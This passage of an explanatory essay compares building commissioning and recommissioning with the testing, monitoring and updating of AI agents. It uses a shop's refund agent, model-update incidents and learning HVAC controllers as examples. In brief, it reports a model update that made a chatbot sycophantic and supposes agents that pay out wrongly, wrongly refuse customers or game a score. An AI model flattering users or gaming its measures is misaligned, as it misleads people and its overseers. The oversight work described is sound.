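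The shop can enforce a hold point more firmly than a builder can, since a builder under pressure might ignore one. The agent can't pay anyone without live payment credentials, so the shop can withhold them from the installation team until the person responsible for release has reviewed the tester's report.

Closing an entry in the issues log takes more work for an agent than for a damper. Suppose the agent pays before looking up the order in one run out of ten. The team rewrites its instructions, and the next run is correct. This is weak evidence that the fault is fixed, since the old version would also have passed a single run 90% of the time. The new version would need to pass 29 runs in a row before the chance of the old version doing the same fell below 5%. The log therefore needs to record how often a fault occurred, as well as what happened, so that the tester can work out how many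 repeat runs to require.

The operator needs a manual written for someone who did not build the agent. For the shop, it would explain how to stop the agent and restore its previous version, and which limits the payment software enforces and which depend on the agent's instructions. It should also list the conditions that call for new tests, such as a new refund policy. Operators can practise stopping the agent and rolling it back during the tests.

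A long list of passed tests can make an operator less watchful. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise software agents. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. But reviewing the code was difficult, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, so the study can't show how common this habit is. The finding is still a good reason to put the untested conditions near the front of the manual. Clerks who handle refunds may be less able than these developers to notice what a test left out.

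### When the deployer can't inspect or keep the model

The shop usually reaches its model over the internet, so it can't examine how the model works, and the developer may replace the model. The shop can still test the model's behaviour, and such tests can show that a system fails without showing why. Commissioning engineers rarely take a chiller apart, and hospitals can measure an algorithm's results on local patients without understanding its internal workings.

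Errors are harder to fix when nobody can find their cause. Mahmood and colleagues cite a commercial medical tool that was less accurate on local cases, and some of its errors there remained unexplained. A shop that can't explain its agent's errors can't correct the model itself, but it can change the agent's instructions, restrict its permissions or choose another model.

Replacement is the more serious problem, because it can make the test results out of date immediately. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to a tool that measures lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Hospital staff ran the old and new versions on the same scans and found that the two versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up care. The comparison showed that results for the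 old version no longer described the tool in use, though it could not by itself show which version was better.

Changes to the surrounding systems can alter an AI's output even when the model stays fixed. In the college's other case, a breast-screening site installed a routine software upgrade on its mammography machines. The AI then flagged nearly half of examinations for recall, three times its previous rate, because the upgrade had altered the images. New thresholds corrected the problem. A new version of the shop's order database could have a similar effect, so the shop's contracts need to cover the suppliers of the surrounding software as well as the model developer. The Royal College of Radiologists likewise advises departments to clarify which duties fall to the AI vendor and which to the supplier of the platform the AI runs on.

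The contract terms that the IAEA recommends for hospitals would suit agents well. Under these terms, the hospital and manufacturer agree on how often updates will come, how long each version will have support, and whether the hospital can return to an earlier one. The manufacturer sets up a test environment before an update and tells the hospital about verified errors that other customers have reported. The system keeps a record of inputs, outputs and errors. If it can't reach its specified performance, the hospital can end the contract. The American College of Radiology also says manufacturers should notify customers before deploying a new version.

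The shop might ask for a dated model version, 60 days' notice before the developer withdraws it, and access to both the old and new versions during that time. It could then test the new version while the old one served customers. The contract should still allow urgent fixes, since the developer may discover a trick that makes the model approve fraudulent refunds. It could require the developer to report each fix at once, and the shop could lower its refund cap until it has repeated the tests.

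The shop also needs a way to tell whether the version has changed. Mahmood and colleagues want vendors of medical AI to supply a reference set of cases with the expected results and tolerances, so that a hospital can check its installed copy. A model developer could do the same. Because a model's answers vary, the shop would compare its score with an expected range. A score well outside the range would suggest that something had changed, though the test could miss changes that leave the score within it.

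A hospital group may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small shop will probably have to accept the developer's standard contract. The shop could instead run an open-weight model on its own servers and keep the model unchanged for as long as it liked. But it would have to maintain the servers and fix security problems itself, and the model might be less capable than the best one it could rent.

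Regulation could give small deployers protections that they can't negotiate for themselves. In Britain, manufacturers of medical devices have a legal duty to monitor their products after sale, while hospitals are responsible for local monitoring. A similar rule for agents could require developers to label every version, give notice of changes and tell deployers about serious faults. A regulator could also examine a model on behalf of thousands of shops that wouldn't get the access to do so themselves, but it couldn't check each shop's permissions and refund rules.

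Rules that only require a human overseer would achieve less. Dhanorkar and colleagues criticise frameworks such as the EU's AI Act, which requires human control of high-risk systems, for assuming that oversight is feasible without specifying what it involves. Deployers will also need the right to refuse or delay updates if the law holds them responsible for their agents, as the American College of Radiology holds medical practices and their doctors ultimately responsible for the care they give with AI. Otherwise, they will be responsible for a system that someone else can change without asking them.

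## Recommissioning and continuous monitoring

A test result describes a system on the day of the test. After handover, sensors drift, valves stick, and operators change settings when someone complains about the cold. To find these problems, the owner can recommission the building every few years or pay for software that checks its data continuously. An agent's deployer has the same choice, but an agent can also change suddenly when someone replaces its model or edits its instructions.

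### How long the savings last

Most of the evidence on how the benefits of commissioning fade concerns energy use, because meters record it. Researchers compare a building's energy use before commissioning, soon after it and some years later, adjusting for the weather.

Engineers retro-commissioned ten buildings at Texas A&M University in 1996 and 1997. *Review on Persistence of Commissioning Benefits in New and Existing Buildings* (Toole and Claridge, 2006) reports that the work was saving $1,192,000 a year by 1998, or 39.1% of the buildings' energy cost. Two years later, the saving had fallen to 32.3%. Three quarters of the loss came from a volleyball arena and one other building, where equipment and controls had broken down, and the savings returned after engineers made repairs. In the other eight buildings, the saving fell only from 32.9% to 30.3%.

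*A Follow-up Study on the Persistence of Savings from the Retrocommissioning* (Claridge and Toole, 2007) covers the same ten buildings an average of eight years after the work. Together, the buildings still used only 56% as much chilled water as before. That total overstates how well the original savings lasted, because engineers had commissioned the two failed buildings a second time in 2001. In the other eight, chilled-water savings had fallen from 45.0% to 36.3%, a loss of roughly a fifth, and hot-water savings from 54.4% to 40.5%, a loss of roughly a quarter. The original researchers had also picked these ten buildings from a list of twenty because their records were the most complete, and buildings with good records are probably better run than most.

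*An Evaluation of Savings and Measure Persistence from Retrocommissioning*, by Bourassa, Piette and Motegi, tracked individual changes, called measures, in eight Sacramento buildings. Engineers had recommended 81 measures, and the owners carried out 48. A few years later, 81% of those 48 were still in place as first set. Operators had abandoned four, all control settings, and altered another five because the original change hadn't solved the problem.

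Results from Illinois were worse. Gunasingh, Lord and Hackel, in *How Retrocommissioning Leads to Long-Term Energy Efficiency*, inspected 28 buildings three to six years after the work and found that 60.8% of the electricity savings remained. The older projects, from 2010 and 2011, had kept 76.4% of their savings, but the more recent ones, from 2013 and 2014, had kept only 49% because two very large buildings with poor results pulled the figure down. As in Texas, a couple of buildings accounted for much of the loss, so the average is a poor guide to how any one building will do.

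These percentages refer to money in Texas, measures in Sacramento and electricity in Illinois, so they can't be used to rank the three programmes. A measure can also be in place but have no effect. Toole and Claridge describe five Intel buildings in Oregon where the central schedule still set the ventilation to its night-time mode at 6 p.m. Staff had overridden it zone by zone, and many conference and training rooms stayed in daytime mode around the clock, which a check of the central schedule alone would have missed.

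### Which fixes lapse first

Toole and Claridge also report on ten buildings that engineers had commissioned when new. Researchers checked 56 of the engineers' fixes at least two years later and found that well over half had lasted. Moved sensors, added valves and changes deep in the control program generally lasted. Settings that an operator could easily change lasted much less often. Four of six occupancy schedules and three of four strategies for running the chillers had lapsed. Likewise, in Illinois, work on filters and airflow lasted best, while lighting controls, start times and thermostat settings lasted worst.

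Hidden component failures may lose more money than lapsed settings do. A larger study of 224 buildings, which Toole and Claridge summarise, concluded that these failures were perhaps the biggest cause of losses. That fits the Texas results, where two breakdowns cost far more than all the edited settings in the other eight buildings. An owner therefore has to look for both the small changes that staff make often and the rare breakdowns that nobody notices.

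Gunasingh and colleagues asked staff why savings had or hadn't lasted. Savings held up better where staff had received some training on the measures, and worse where people involved in the original work had left. Renovations also hurt savings, because contractors often overwrote or deleted the settings. Buildings with controls managed by an outside firm did better than those run by their own staff, who often overrode settings to deal with urgent complaints. With 28 buildings and a set of interviews, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of training from the effects of good building management in general. One office building in Colorado kept 83% of its electricity savings and all of its gas savings for seven years, even though its entire operating staff changed.

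The people who replace the original staff also need to know what was done, but for nearly all of the ten new buildings, the commissioning report was hard to find or wasn't on site.

An agent's instructions are about as easy to change as a thermostat setting. Suppose the refund agent's instructions include "look up the order before paying" because an early version sometimes paid first. A new manager who wants faster replies and doesn't know about that fault may delete the line. A note beside each line could record the fault it prevents and the test that would catch that fault if it returned. Fewer people can edit limits in the payment software, which are more like changes deep in a building's control program.

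Locking everything would be a mistake, though. Operators altered the five measures in Sacramento after they had tried the engineers' advice, found that it didn't work and looked for something better. A shop can let its staff improve the instructions if each edit is tested before it reaches customers.

### What monitoring costs and saves

In *Where's the Beef in Continuous Commissioning?*, Hart argues for monitoring-based commissioning over a study every three to five years. Hart worked for EnerNOC, which sold the service, and drew on its work in about 140 buildings. Hart points out that a large building has more than 5,000 sensors, valves and other points, too many for engineers to analyse in one visit, and that a sensor can fail the day after they submit their report.

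The software Hart's team used searched for faults, estimated what each one was costing, and listed the most expensive first. Engineers then investigated the most expensive ones and advised the building's operators. Hart insists that the engineers are necessary, because operators who got only a dashboard often lacked the time or skill to act on it.

*Building Commissioning Costs and Savings Across Three Decades*, by Crowe, Mills and colleagues, had the largest collection of results as of 2020. It divides projects in existing buildings into three groups.

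| Type of project | Median energy saving | Projects with savings data | Median cost per square foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run through a utility's programme | 5% | 298 | $0.25 |
| Utility programme with monitoring | 9% | 41 | $1.45 |
| Outside utility programmes | 14% | 107 | $0.24 |

Monitored projects saved nearly twice as much as other utility projects but cost almost six times as much. Their median payback time was 3.2 years, compared with 1.1 years for projects outside utility programmes. The extra cost probably includes meters and some larger repairs as well as monitoring. Hart reports higher savings, typically 11–20%, but as a share of the energy the software monitors rather than of the whole building's use.

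Crowe and colleagues couldn't establish what caused the differences between the groups, because owners weren't assigned to a group at random and there was no control group of similar buildings that hadn't been commissioned. Their data came from engineers' project records. Two utilities supplied most of the recent records and included every project from a given period, so they couldn't select only their successes. Projects outside utility programmes may have saved more because the engineers had larger budgets and could work on every fuel, or because the buildings started in worse condition.

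A comparison group would help to separate these explanations. Suppose energy use falls by 9% in commissioned buildings and by 4% in similar buildings nearby over the same years because electricity prices rose. Commissioning then accounts for about 5 points of the fall. Something like this may have happened in Sacramento, where savings peaked in 2001 at five of the eight sites. California had an energy crisis that year, and Bourassa and colleagues think the peak was very likely due to emergency measures. Annual savings at the eight sites then dropped by a quarter in two years, but part of that drop may have been due to the end of the emergency.

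The lack of a comparison group can also make commissioning look worse than it is. Buildings that nobody commissions wear out too, so a commissioned building that is back to its old energy use after ten years may still be using less than it would have without the work.

The main reason to pay for monitoring after the first year is to make savings last longer, but Crowe and colleagues couldn't determine whether it does. Their data suggest that monitoring would be most useful for control settings. In two utility programmes, 95% of the 3,695 measures were changes to schedules, setpoints and other control logic, a category that includes the settings operators most easily undo.

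### How often to check again

An owner who relies on periodic checks has to choose an interval. Suppose that one check costs C, that faults arise λ times a year on average, and that each fault costs L a year for as long as it stays hidden. If engineers check every T years, the checks cost C/T a year. A fault can arise at any time between two checks, so on average it waits T/2 years until the next one. The total is

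yearly cost = C/T + λLT/2

A shorter interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The cost is lowest where its derivative, −C/T² + λL/2, equals zero, which gives

best interval = √(2C ÷ λL)

One of Hart's cases gives a realistic value for L. An air-handling unit at a university was running day and night. Hart's team had it switched to a night setting, but a few weeks later the data showed it running around the clock again, starting at 5 p.m. on a Tuesday. The chess club met in the building at that hour and had asked the janitor to do something about the cooling, so he pushed the override switch with a broomstick. Hart estimated the waste at $20,000 a year, and the university prevented it with a $5 padlock. Nobody had complained, because the rooms were comfortable.

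If a fault like that arises once every two years (λ = 0.5) and a check costs $2,000, the best interval is about 0.63 years, or seven and a half months.

| Time between checks | Cost of checks per year | Cost of hidden faults per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $8,000 | $1,250 | $9,250 |
| 7.6 months | $3,160 | $3,160 | $6,320 |
| 1 year | $2,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| 3 years | $670 | $15,000 | $15,670 |

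Checking yearly costs only about a tenth more than checking at the best interval, so the owner doesn't need accurate figures to make a decent choice. The best interval also shrinks only with the square root of the cost of faults, so if faults become four times as expensive, the owner should check twice as often.

The formula assumes that every check finds every fault. If a check has only a 50% chance of finding a given fault, the fault stays hidden for an average of one and a half intervals instead of half an interval, and the best interval drops to about four and a half months. A short retest of an agent is likely to miss some faults too.

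By the same figures, software that found each fault within a week would cut the cost of hidden faults to about $190 a year. The owner in this example would save money if the software and the staff time spent on false alarms together cost less than about $6,100 a year. Hart found it hard to justify the service for sites that spend less than $1 million a year on energy.

A fixed interval makes sense when every day is equally risky, which is roughly true of wear, such as a slowly drifting sensor. But an agent's riskiest days are likely to be the ones when somebody replaces its model, instructions or tools. If the shop checks its agent on March 1 and the developer updates the model on March 2, any fault in the update can do damage for nearly the whole interval, instead of the half interval the formula gives as an average.

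On such a day, the shop can compare the cost of an immediate test with the loss it would prevent. Say a retest costs $200, a serious fault would cost $500 a day, and the next scheduled check is 30 days away. An undetected fault would cost $15,000 by then, so testing immediately is worthwhile if the update has more than a 1 in 75 chance of causing one.

At a California university, a short power cut reset the air-handling controllers from their new settings to running all day, every day. Hart's team noticed only because it was still collecting data to verify the savings. If the power cut had happened two months later, the fault could have gone on for months.

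### Updates that passed their tests

Developers test updates before releasing them, but three cases from 2025 and 2026 show how faults still got through. All three accounts come mainly from the companies involved, and companies that publish nothing may have had worse failures, so the cases can't show how often updates go wrong.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. The updated model endorsed users' doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's standard tests looked good and that a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and user feedback. None of its release tests measured sycophancy.

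The user trial was OpenAI's closest equivalent to an on-site test, but its result was misleading because it measured approval, and a model that flatters people may well get more of it. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which probably made the problem worse. Each change in the update had looked beneficial alone, but the company's early view was that together they did harm. Building engineers run integrated tests to find this kind of fault.

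OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, so a business that retested only after announcements would have had no reason to retest.

In August and September 2025, users complained for weeks that the answers from Anthropic's Claude were getting worse. Three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs the models caused the decline. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses more often than it should have. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that the trouble at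 first looked like normal variation. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had found the causes by September 12 and closed the incident five days later.

A customer who recorded only the model's name would have seen no change. Anthropic's own tests also missed the decline. In *Anthropic*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Hart's team found a similar problem in an office where a chilled-water valve never closed completely. Heaters further along the ducts rewarmed the air, so the occupants were comfortable while the fault wasted about $9,000 a year. A test that checks only the final result, such as a temperature or an answer, is likely to miss faults that another part of the system corrects. Counting the corrections would reveal more. For the refund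 agent, that could mean recording how many failed tool calls it makes for each completed refund.

**Anthropic, March and April 2026.** Three changes hurt Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes each of them:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default "reasoning effort", which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Its tests had shown slightly weaker results for much shorter waits. Users preferred the stronger results, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
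- On March 26, it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of tests had found no harm. A broader set later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

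The faults in these cases were in a setting, the handling of memory and the instructions, which are the parts a deployer changes most often. None were in the model itself. Each change reached different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague, uneven decline.

The bug of March 26 had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. To find it, a tester would have had to leave a session idle for more than an hour and then continue it for several turns. An unrelated experiment also hid the bug in most sessions when staff tried to reproduce it. Employees were using different builds from the public (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic now wants more of them to use exactly what customers use, much as commissioning engineers test the installed unit instead of the one in the factory.

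Small losses of quality also take many test runs to detect. If an agent's success rate fell from 80% to 77%, a tester would need about 2,900 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of noticing. Anthropic found the harmful instruction by deleting lines from the instructions and retesting the model. It now tests every change to Claude Code's instructions with a broad set of evaluations and plans trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality.

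### When to retest an agent

These cases suggest a list of events after which a deployer should test again. The table applies them to the refund agent.

| Event | What might have gone wrong | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Almost anything | The full set of tests |
| Provider reports degraded performance | Weaker answers under the same version name | A fixed set of reference cases, now and after the repair |
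| Changed default, such as reasoning effort | Less checking before a payment | Reference cases and the harder past requests |
| Edited instructions | A rule lost, or two rules in conflict | The full set, first with all edits together |
| Changed tool, tool description or order database | Misread amounts, stale records | Tests of that tool, then complete refunds |
| New credentials or permissions | Wider access than intended | Attempts at forbidden actions with the live credentials |
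| Change in how the software stores or clears memory | Forgotten steps, repeated payments | Long conversations with pauses |
| New refund policy or product line | Old rules applied to new cases | New cases written for the change |
| New operator | Slow or wrong response to a fault | A practice stop and rollback |
| Set date | Changes that nobody announced | Reference cases and a sample of recent requests |

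Some of these events are easy to miss. OpenAI's status notice *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on October 27, listed three affected services for developers. Eight minutes after it went up, it gave no cause and didn't specify whether the model's answers had become worse or only slower. The shop can subscribe to notices like this and have each one automatically start a run of the reference cases. A small set could finish within minutes. The agent carries on if the scores are normal; otherwise, the shop can lower the refund cap until the provider fixes the fault.

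Scheduled tests are still necessary because some events happen without notice. OpenAI's 2025 update was one, and so were Anthropic's infrastructure faults until the company recognised them. Changes an agent makes to itself, for instance through what it remembers, are harder to tie to any event.

If the list of triggers is so long that correcting a comma in the instructions requires a full day of tests, staff will either skip the tests or save up their edits and release twenty at once. Releasing edits in batches is reasonable as long as the shop tests the combined version, which is what customers will get. If the score falls, the team can find the cause by removing the edits one at a time, as Anthropic did. For riskier edits, the shop could also start with a limited live release.

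Gunasingh and colleagues recommend a similar approach for buildings, in which engineers make a short visit to every site a couple of years after the main work and more closely monitor sites with known risks, such as a recent renovation. A shop whose agent has just received a new model and a new manager in the same month would need the closer monitoring.

### What sensors and logs can detect

A building monitor compares readings with what physics predicts. In the case of the leaking valve, the automation system had commanded the valve to close, yet the supply air stayed colder than its target. That happens only when something is broken, so the software could raise an alarm without feedback from the occupants.

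An agent's log contains requests, tool calls, amounts, times and often the model's written reasoning. Some refund rules are as definite as the rule for the valve, so software can flag two payments for one order, a payment without an earlier lookup, or a refund above the limit. As in the functional tests, the software should read the payments from the ledger rather than the agent's report. No equally definite rule exists for judging whether the agent was right to doubt a customer's story.

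Logs can still show a change in how an agent works before anyone knows whether its results are worse. During the trouble with Claude Code, a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. Anthropic's later account doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms in the two match closely. A shop could track the share of refunds in which its agent reads the return policy before deciding. If the share falls from 95% to 60% in a week, somebody should find out why, even if every refund so far looks correct.

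When a change is smaller, it is harder to distinguish a fault from ordinary variation. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests a day and normally passes 10% of them to staff. Chance alone will move that figure by about one percentage point from day to day, so a drop to 9% on one day is not evidence of a fault. An average of 9% over 30 days would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The shop can detect small changes by averaging over a longer period, but it will detect them later, and by then the mix of requests may have changed for reasons unrelated to any fault, such as Christmas.

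False alarms limit both kinds of monitoring. Hart acknowledges that buildings need elaborate rules to avoid too many of them, but gives no rate. Even a low rate can make most alarms false. If software checks 5,000 points once a day and raises a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks, it will produce about 1,800 a year. In a building with 50 real faults a year, about 97% of the alarms would be false.

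The refund agent has the same problem. If it makes 10,000 refunds a day, 10 of them wrong, and a monitor flags 90% of the wrong ones and 1% of the correct ones, staff would have to read about 109 cases to find 9 errors. That might take someone half a day, which is manageable at this volume. But people who find nothing wrong in eleven cases out of twelve may start to approve them without reading, and the wrong refunds would then go through even though the monitor had flagged them.

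Hart's team ranked faults by cost, and a shop could likewise rank flagged refunds by the amount at stake. An engineer can check a doubtful valve alarm by inspecting the valve, but a disputed refund may have no agreed answer, so the shop can't always establish whether an alarm was false. It would be sensible to have two people judge a sample of the flagged cases independently, and to check how often they agree, before trusting any figure for the monitor's accuracy.

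The meters used for monitoring can also fail. When Claridge and Toole returned to the Texas buildings, many of the original meters had begun to give suspicious or plainly wrong readings. Five of the buildings had new meters. For the other five, the researchers used the most recent year in which the data seemed plausible. They had little alternative, but real deterioration can look implausible, so this choice may have excluded some bad results. In one building, hot-water use had risen to 66% above its level before the original work, and they couldn't tell whether the fault was in the building or the meter.

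A log monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one that has found no problems. The shop can test its monitor every week by placing a deliberate error, such as a double refund, among its marked test orders and timing how long the alarm takes to reach a person.

### Harms that no sensor records

Claridge (2006), in *Methodologies for Determining Persistence of Commissioning Benefits*, separates benefits that engineers can measure, including those in energy, water, temperature and air quality, from benefits they can't easily measure, including occupants' productivity and operators' skill. For the second group, Claridge proposes only to check whether each commissioning measure is still in place. This is better than nothing, but the overridden schedules in Oregon show that it may prove little.

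Measurements can be misleading even where good meters exist, as one of Claridge's examples shows. Engineers sometimes find a building's outdoor dampers completely shut, which leaves the occupants with too little fresh air. Opening the dampers properly raises energy use, because the building now has to heat or cool the outdoor air. A monitor that tracked only energy would flag the repair as a new fault, and would have rated the building well during the months when the dampers were shut. Claridge's remedy is to raise the energy baseline to what the building would have used with enough fresh air, so that the repair doesn't count as waste.

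A shop that judged its refund agent by how much money it paid out would make the same mistake, because wrongly refusing customers saves money. Some of those customers will complain, but others will give up and shop elsewhere, and the log will show only a polite conversation that ended without a payment. Complaints are also a poor measure of this harm because people who write confidently and know their rights complain more readily than others, so the shop would hear least from the customers most likely to accept an unfair refusal.

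To find such cases, somebody has to check decisions that raised no alarm. Staff could read a random sample of refusals each week, with the agent's decision hidden until they have made their own. If they read 100 and would have paid 4, the shop can estimate that 4% of refusals are wrong, a harm that doesn't appear in its other records. The estimate is rough, since the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 10%. The shop could also phone a few of the customers, because the conversation alone may not show that someone misunderstood a question.

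Reading conversations raises a privacy question that buildings mostly avoid, because a duct sensor doesn't record what anyone said. In 2025, Anthropic had good reason to limit its engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users hadn't reported, but the limits slowed the search for the faults. A shop can decide in advance who may read which conversations, remove names and addresses from the weekly sample, and tell customers that staff review some cases. It can also send the agent a few invented claims each month through its marked test accounts. Staff can read those conversations freely and already know the right answers.

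## Controllers that keep learning after approval

Retesting after every change is practical when changes are occasional, but a controller that learns from its own results may change every night. Building engineers already face this problem with heating and cooling systems that use reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions, scores the results and shifts towards the actions that score well.

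### Monday's test and Tuesday's valve

A conventional controller sets a chilled-water valve with a fixed formula, which opens the valve further the more the room's temperature exceeds its target. A learning controller replaces the formula with thousands of adjustable numbers. Every few minutes it takes in readings such as temperature, humidity and energy use, and chooses a valve position. The next readings determine a score, which is lower if the room is uncomfortable or the system uses a lot of energy. Training adjusts the numbers so that the controller chooses high-scoring positions more often.

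A badly designed score can do as much damage as a badly written requirement. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning controller for hotels. The controller's score includes no bonus for unusually low energy use, because the controller could have earned it by keeping the valve shut while the rooms overheated.

Suppose a controller that keeps learning passes its functional test on Monday and trains on Monday's readings overnight. On Tuesday, it might open a valve to 45% instead of 30% at the same room temperature. The test record is still accurate for the version tested on Monday, but that version is no longer running.

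Repeating a controller's training may not produce the same controller. Prakash, Touzani and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Buildings*, trained two controllers that differed only in the random numbers used to start the training. In shadow operation on a test building, their supply air temperature setpoints differed by 4.28°C on average.

Freezing a controller's learning before the test is the obvious remedy, but the controller can then become outdated. *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings* (Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2020) compared a frozen controller with one retrained every week, in a simulation based on data from a university building. Over 31 weeks, the retrained controller used about 7% less heating energy than the building's existing rules, while the frozen one used about 55% more than those rules. The frozen controller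 was last trained in warm weather, and it kept the supply air too cool when autumn came. The figures come from one simulated building and may not apply elsewhere.

Engineers can also turn an advanced controller's behaviour into ordinary rules. *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* (Henze, Kircher and Braun, 2024) describes an office building where a controller that planned ahead cut the rooftop units' energy use by about 40% over 31 test days. The site's engineers then programmed simple schedules that imitated the controller and kept much of the saving. A commissioning provider can test such schedules in the usual way.

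A mathematical guarantee, like a test, applies only to the version of the controller that was analyzed. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) certified that a trained controller would stay within its limits in simulation, with a margin of about 2°C. The analysis took place after training, so any further training would require a new certificate.

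### A hotel controller behind fixed limits

The system built by Ali and colleagues runs on a small computer in each hotel and works on a five-minute cycle. One program forecasts temperatures, a second chooses valve positions, and a third estimates how much energy the hotel would have used under its ordinary controls. The valve program exists in two versions. A frozen version has been in shadow operation on 104 units at one hotel since September 19, 2026. The newer version is designed to learn every night:

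1. During the day, the software records the readings, the valve command that was actually carried out, and the result.
2. At 2 a.m., the learner makes up to 10,000 small adjustments, based on that day's records and older ones. A penalty discourages it from moving far from the frozen version's choices.
3. An evaluator scores the new candidate on Sundays that the learner has not trained on.
4. If the candidate is accepted, the system swaps it in between two decisions. Staff can undo the swap by copying the old file back.

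No learned part of the system can change the limits on the valve. The valve can move by at most 10 percentage points per cycle, so it needs about 50 minutes to go from closed to fully open. Another rule prevents small or overly frequent movements. A unit can take control only after at least five hours in shadow operation with a predicted violation rate below 40%, or when an operator decides to put it in control. If the measured rate reaches 60%, the system automatically returns the unit to shadow operation. A separate program sends commands to the building and ignores any unit that isn't registered as live.

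These limits restrict the valve's movement more tightly than they protect the guests' comfort. A valve could shut fully within an hour on a hot afternoon without breaking the movement rules. If a violation means an uncomfortable room, a unit could leave the room uncomfortable half the time and still keep control. An owner would probably want stricter thresholds.

The learner also has no access to the energy baseline, so it can't alter the baseline to make its savings look larger. The baseline predicts daily energy use from the weather, and Ali and colleagues fitted it only to days when the ordinary controls ran the building. At a second hotel, its predicted total for 46 days not used in the fitting was within 0.07% of the metered total. Errors on individual days were much larger, typically around 9–13%, but largely cancelled out. In another period, the predicted total was off by 7.85%, more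 than the 5% limit set for the baseline, because the hotel had started using more energy in similar weather. The baseline therefore needs periodic checks too.

Ali and colleagues separate five levels of evidence, each of which supports a different kind of claim.

| Level of evidence | What it can show | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison in a simulator | How the controller performs in the simulator | Done for the frozen version |
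| Scores on past days | How its choices compare with recorded ones | Sixty days of replayed data |
| Shadow operation | Whether its live proposals make sense | Frozen version running; no live results published for the learning version |
| Active pilot | Effects on comfort and energy use | Not started |
| Certified savings | Energy saved against the baseline | Not started |

Early results from shadow operation are mixed. The frozen version generally proposed opening the valves further in warmer rooms, as it should. Its proposals for fan-coil units, which cool individual rooms and were not included in its training, swung between extremes. A faulty meter prevented any calculation of energy savings. In the replayed data, an early design of the nightly learner drifted 49 to 90 percentage points away from the existing controller's valve positions, so the later design penalizes moving too far.

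Ali and colleagues conclude that the replay shows the system is fit to take control. That conclusion seems premature for the corrected learner, since they have published its targets for the first four weeks but not its results. Neither version has yet controlled a valve in a real building, so nobody knows whether the system saves energy or keeps guests comfortable.

The project also shows why a tester shouldn't rely on status labels. At one point, 78 of the 104 units were labeled active while the software was still withholding their commands. The team's tests caught the mistake. The log of commands sent to the building was accurate and contained none from the learning controller.

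### Trials in occupied buildings

In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) let a learning controller set the thermostat in an occupied Indiana house for a month and updated it daily. Most of its learned parameters were still changing when the trial ended, and one had drifted to a value that implied sunshine cooled the house.

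The controller cut the heat pump's energy use by about 21%, though the true figure could plausibly be from 3% to 38%. Much of the saving came from keeping the house cooler, and adjusting for indoor temperature reduced it to 8%. A fixed rule kept the thermostat setting at 17°C or above throughout, but the occupants still reported discomfort three times. Two of those reports came when the house was at 18°C, the temperature they had said they preferred for that time of day.

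The trial also revealed one way false data can enter training. If a network fault stops a command from reaching the thermostat but the log records it as carried out, the controller learns from an action that never happened. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading back the thermostat's setting before using the result for training.

Trials like this are rare. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers covering 206 tests in real buildings, only 23 of which used reinforcement learning. All the researchers who used it first trained the controller in a simulator. The reviewers judged that 71% of the papers used methods that could give unreliable estimates of savings. They recommend comparing the controller's results with measurements from the same building or a similar one, controlling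 the whole building or accounting for heat that flows between its parts, and running the test for at least a week, preferably a month.

Short tests can overstate a new controller's energy savings because buildings store heat. If the controller lets the rooms cool down, the warm walls keep heating them for a few days. After the test, the old controller has to use extra energy to warm the walls again. In homes, reported energy savings averaged 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones, though there were only four short tests. A short trial could similarly overstate an AI agent's benefits. During its first week, a refund agent benefits from the tidy records its human predecessors kept, and it may leave behind disputes that staff have to settle later.

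Longer trials create a different problem for a system that learns, because the controller changes during the trial. Ali and colleagues calculate that measuring a 10% energy saving with even moderate confidence would take about four weeks, and a 5% saving about four months. In four months, nightly learning could produce around 120 versions of the controller. The trial would show how well the learning process had worked in that building, but give much less evidence about the version running on the last day.

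### Approving the limits, the update procedure and the fallback

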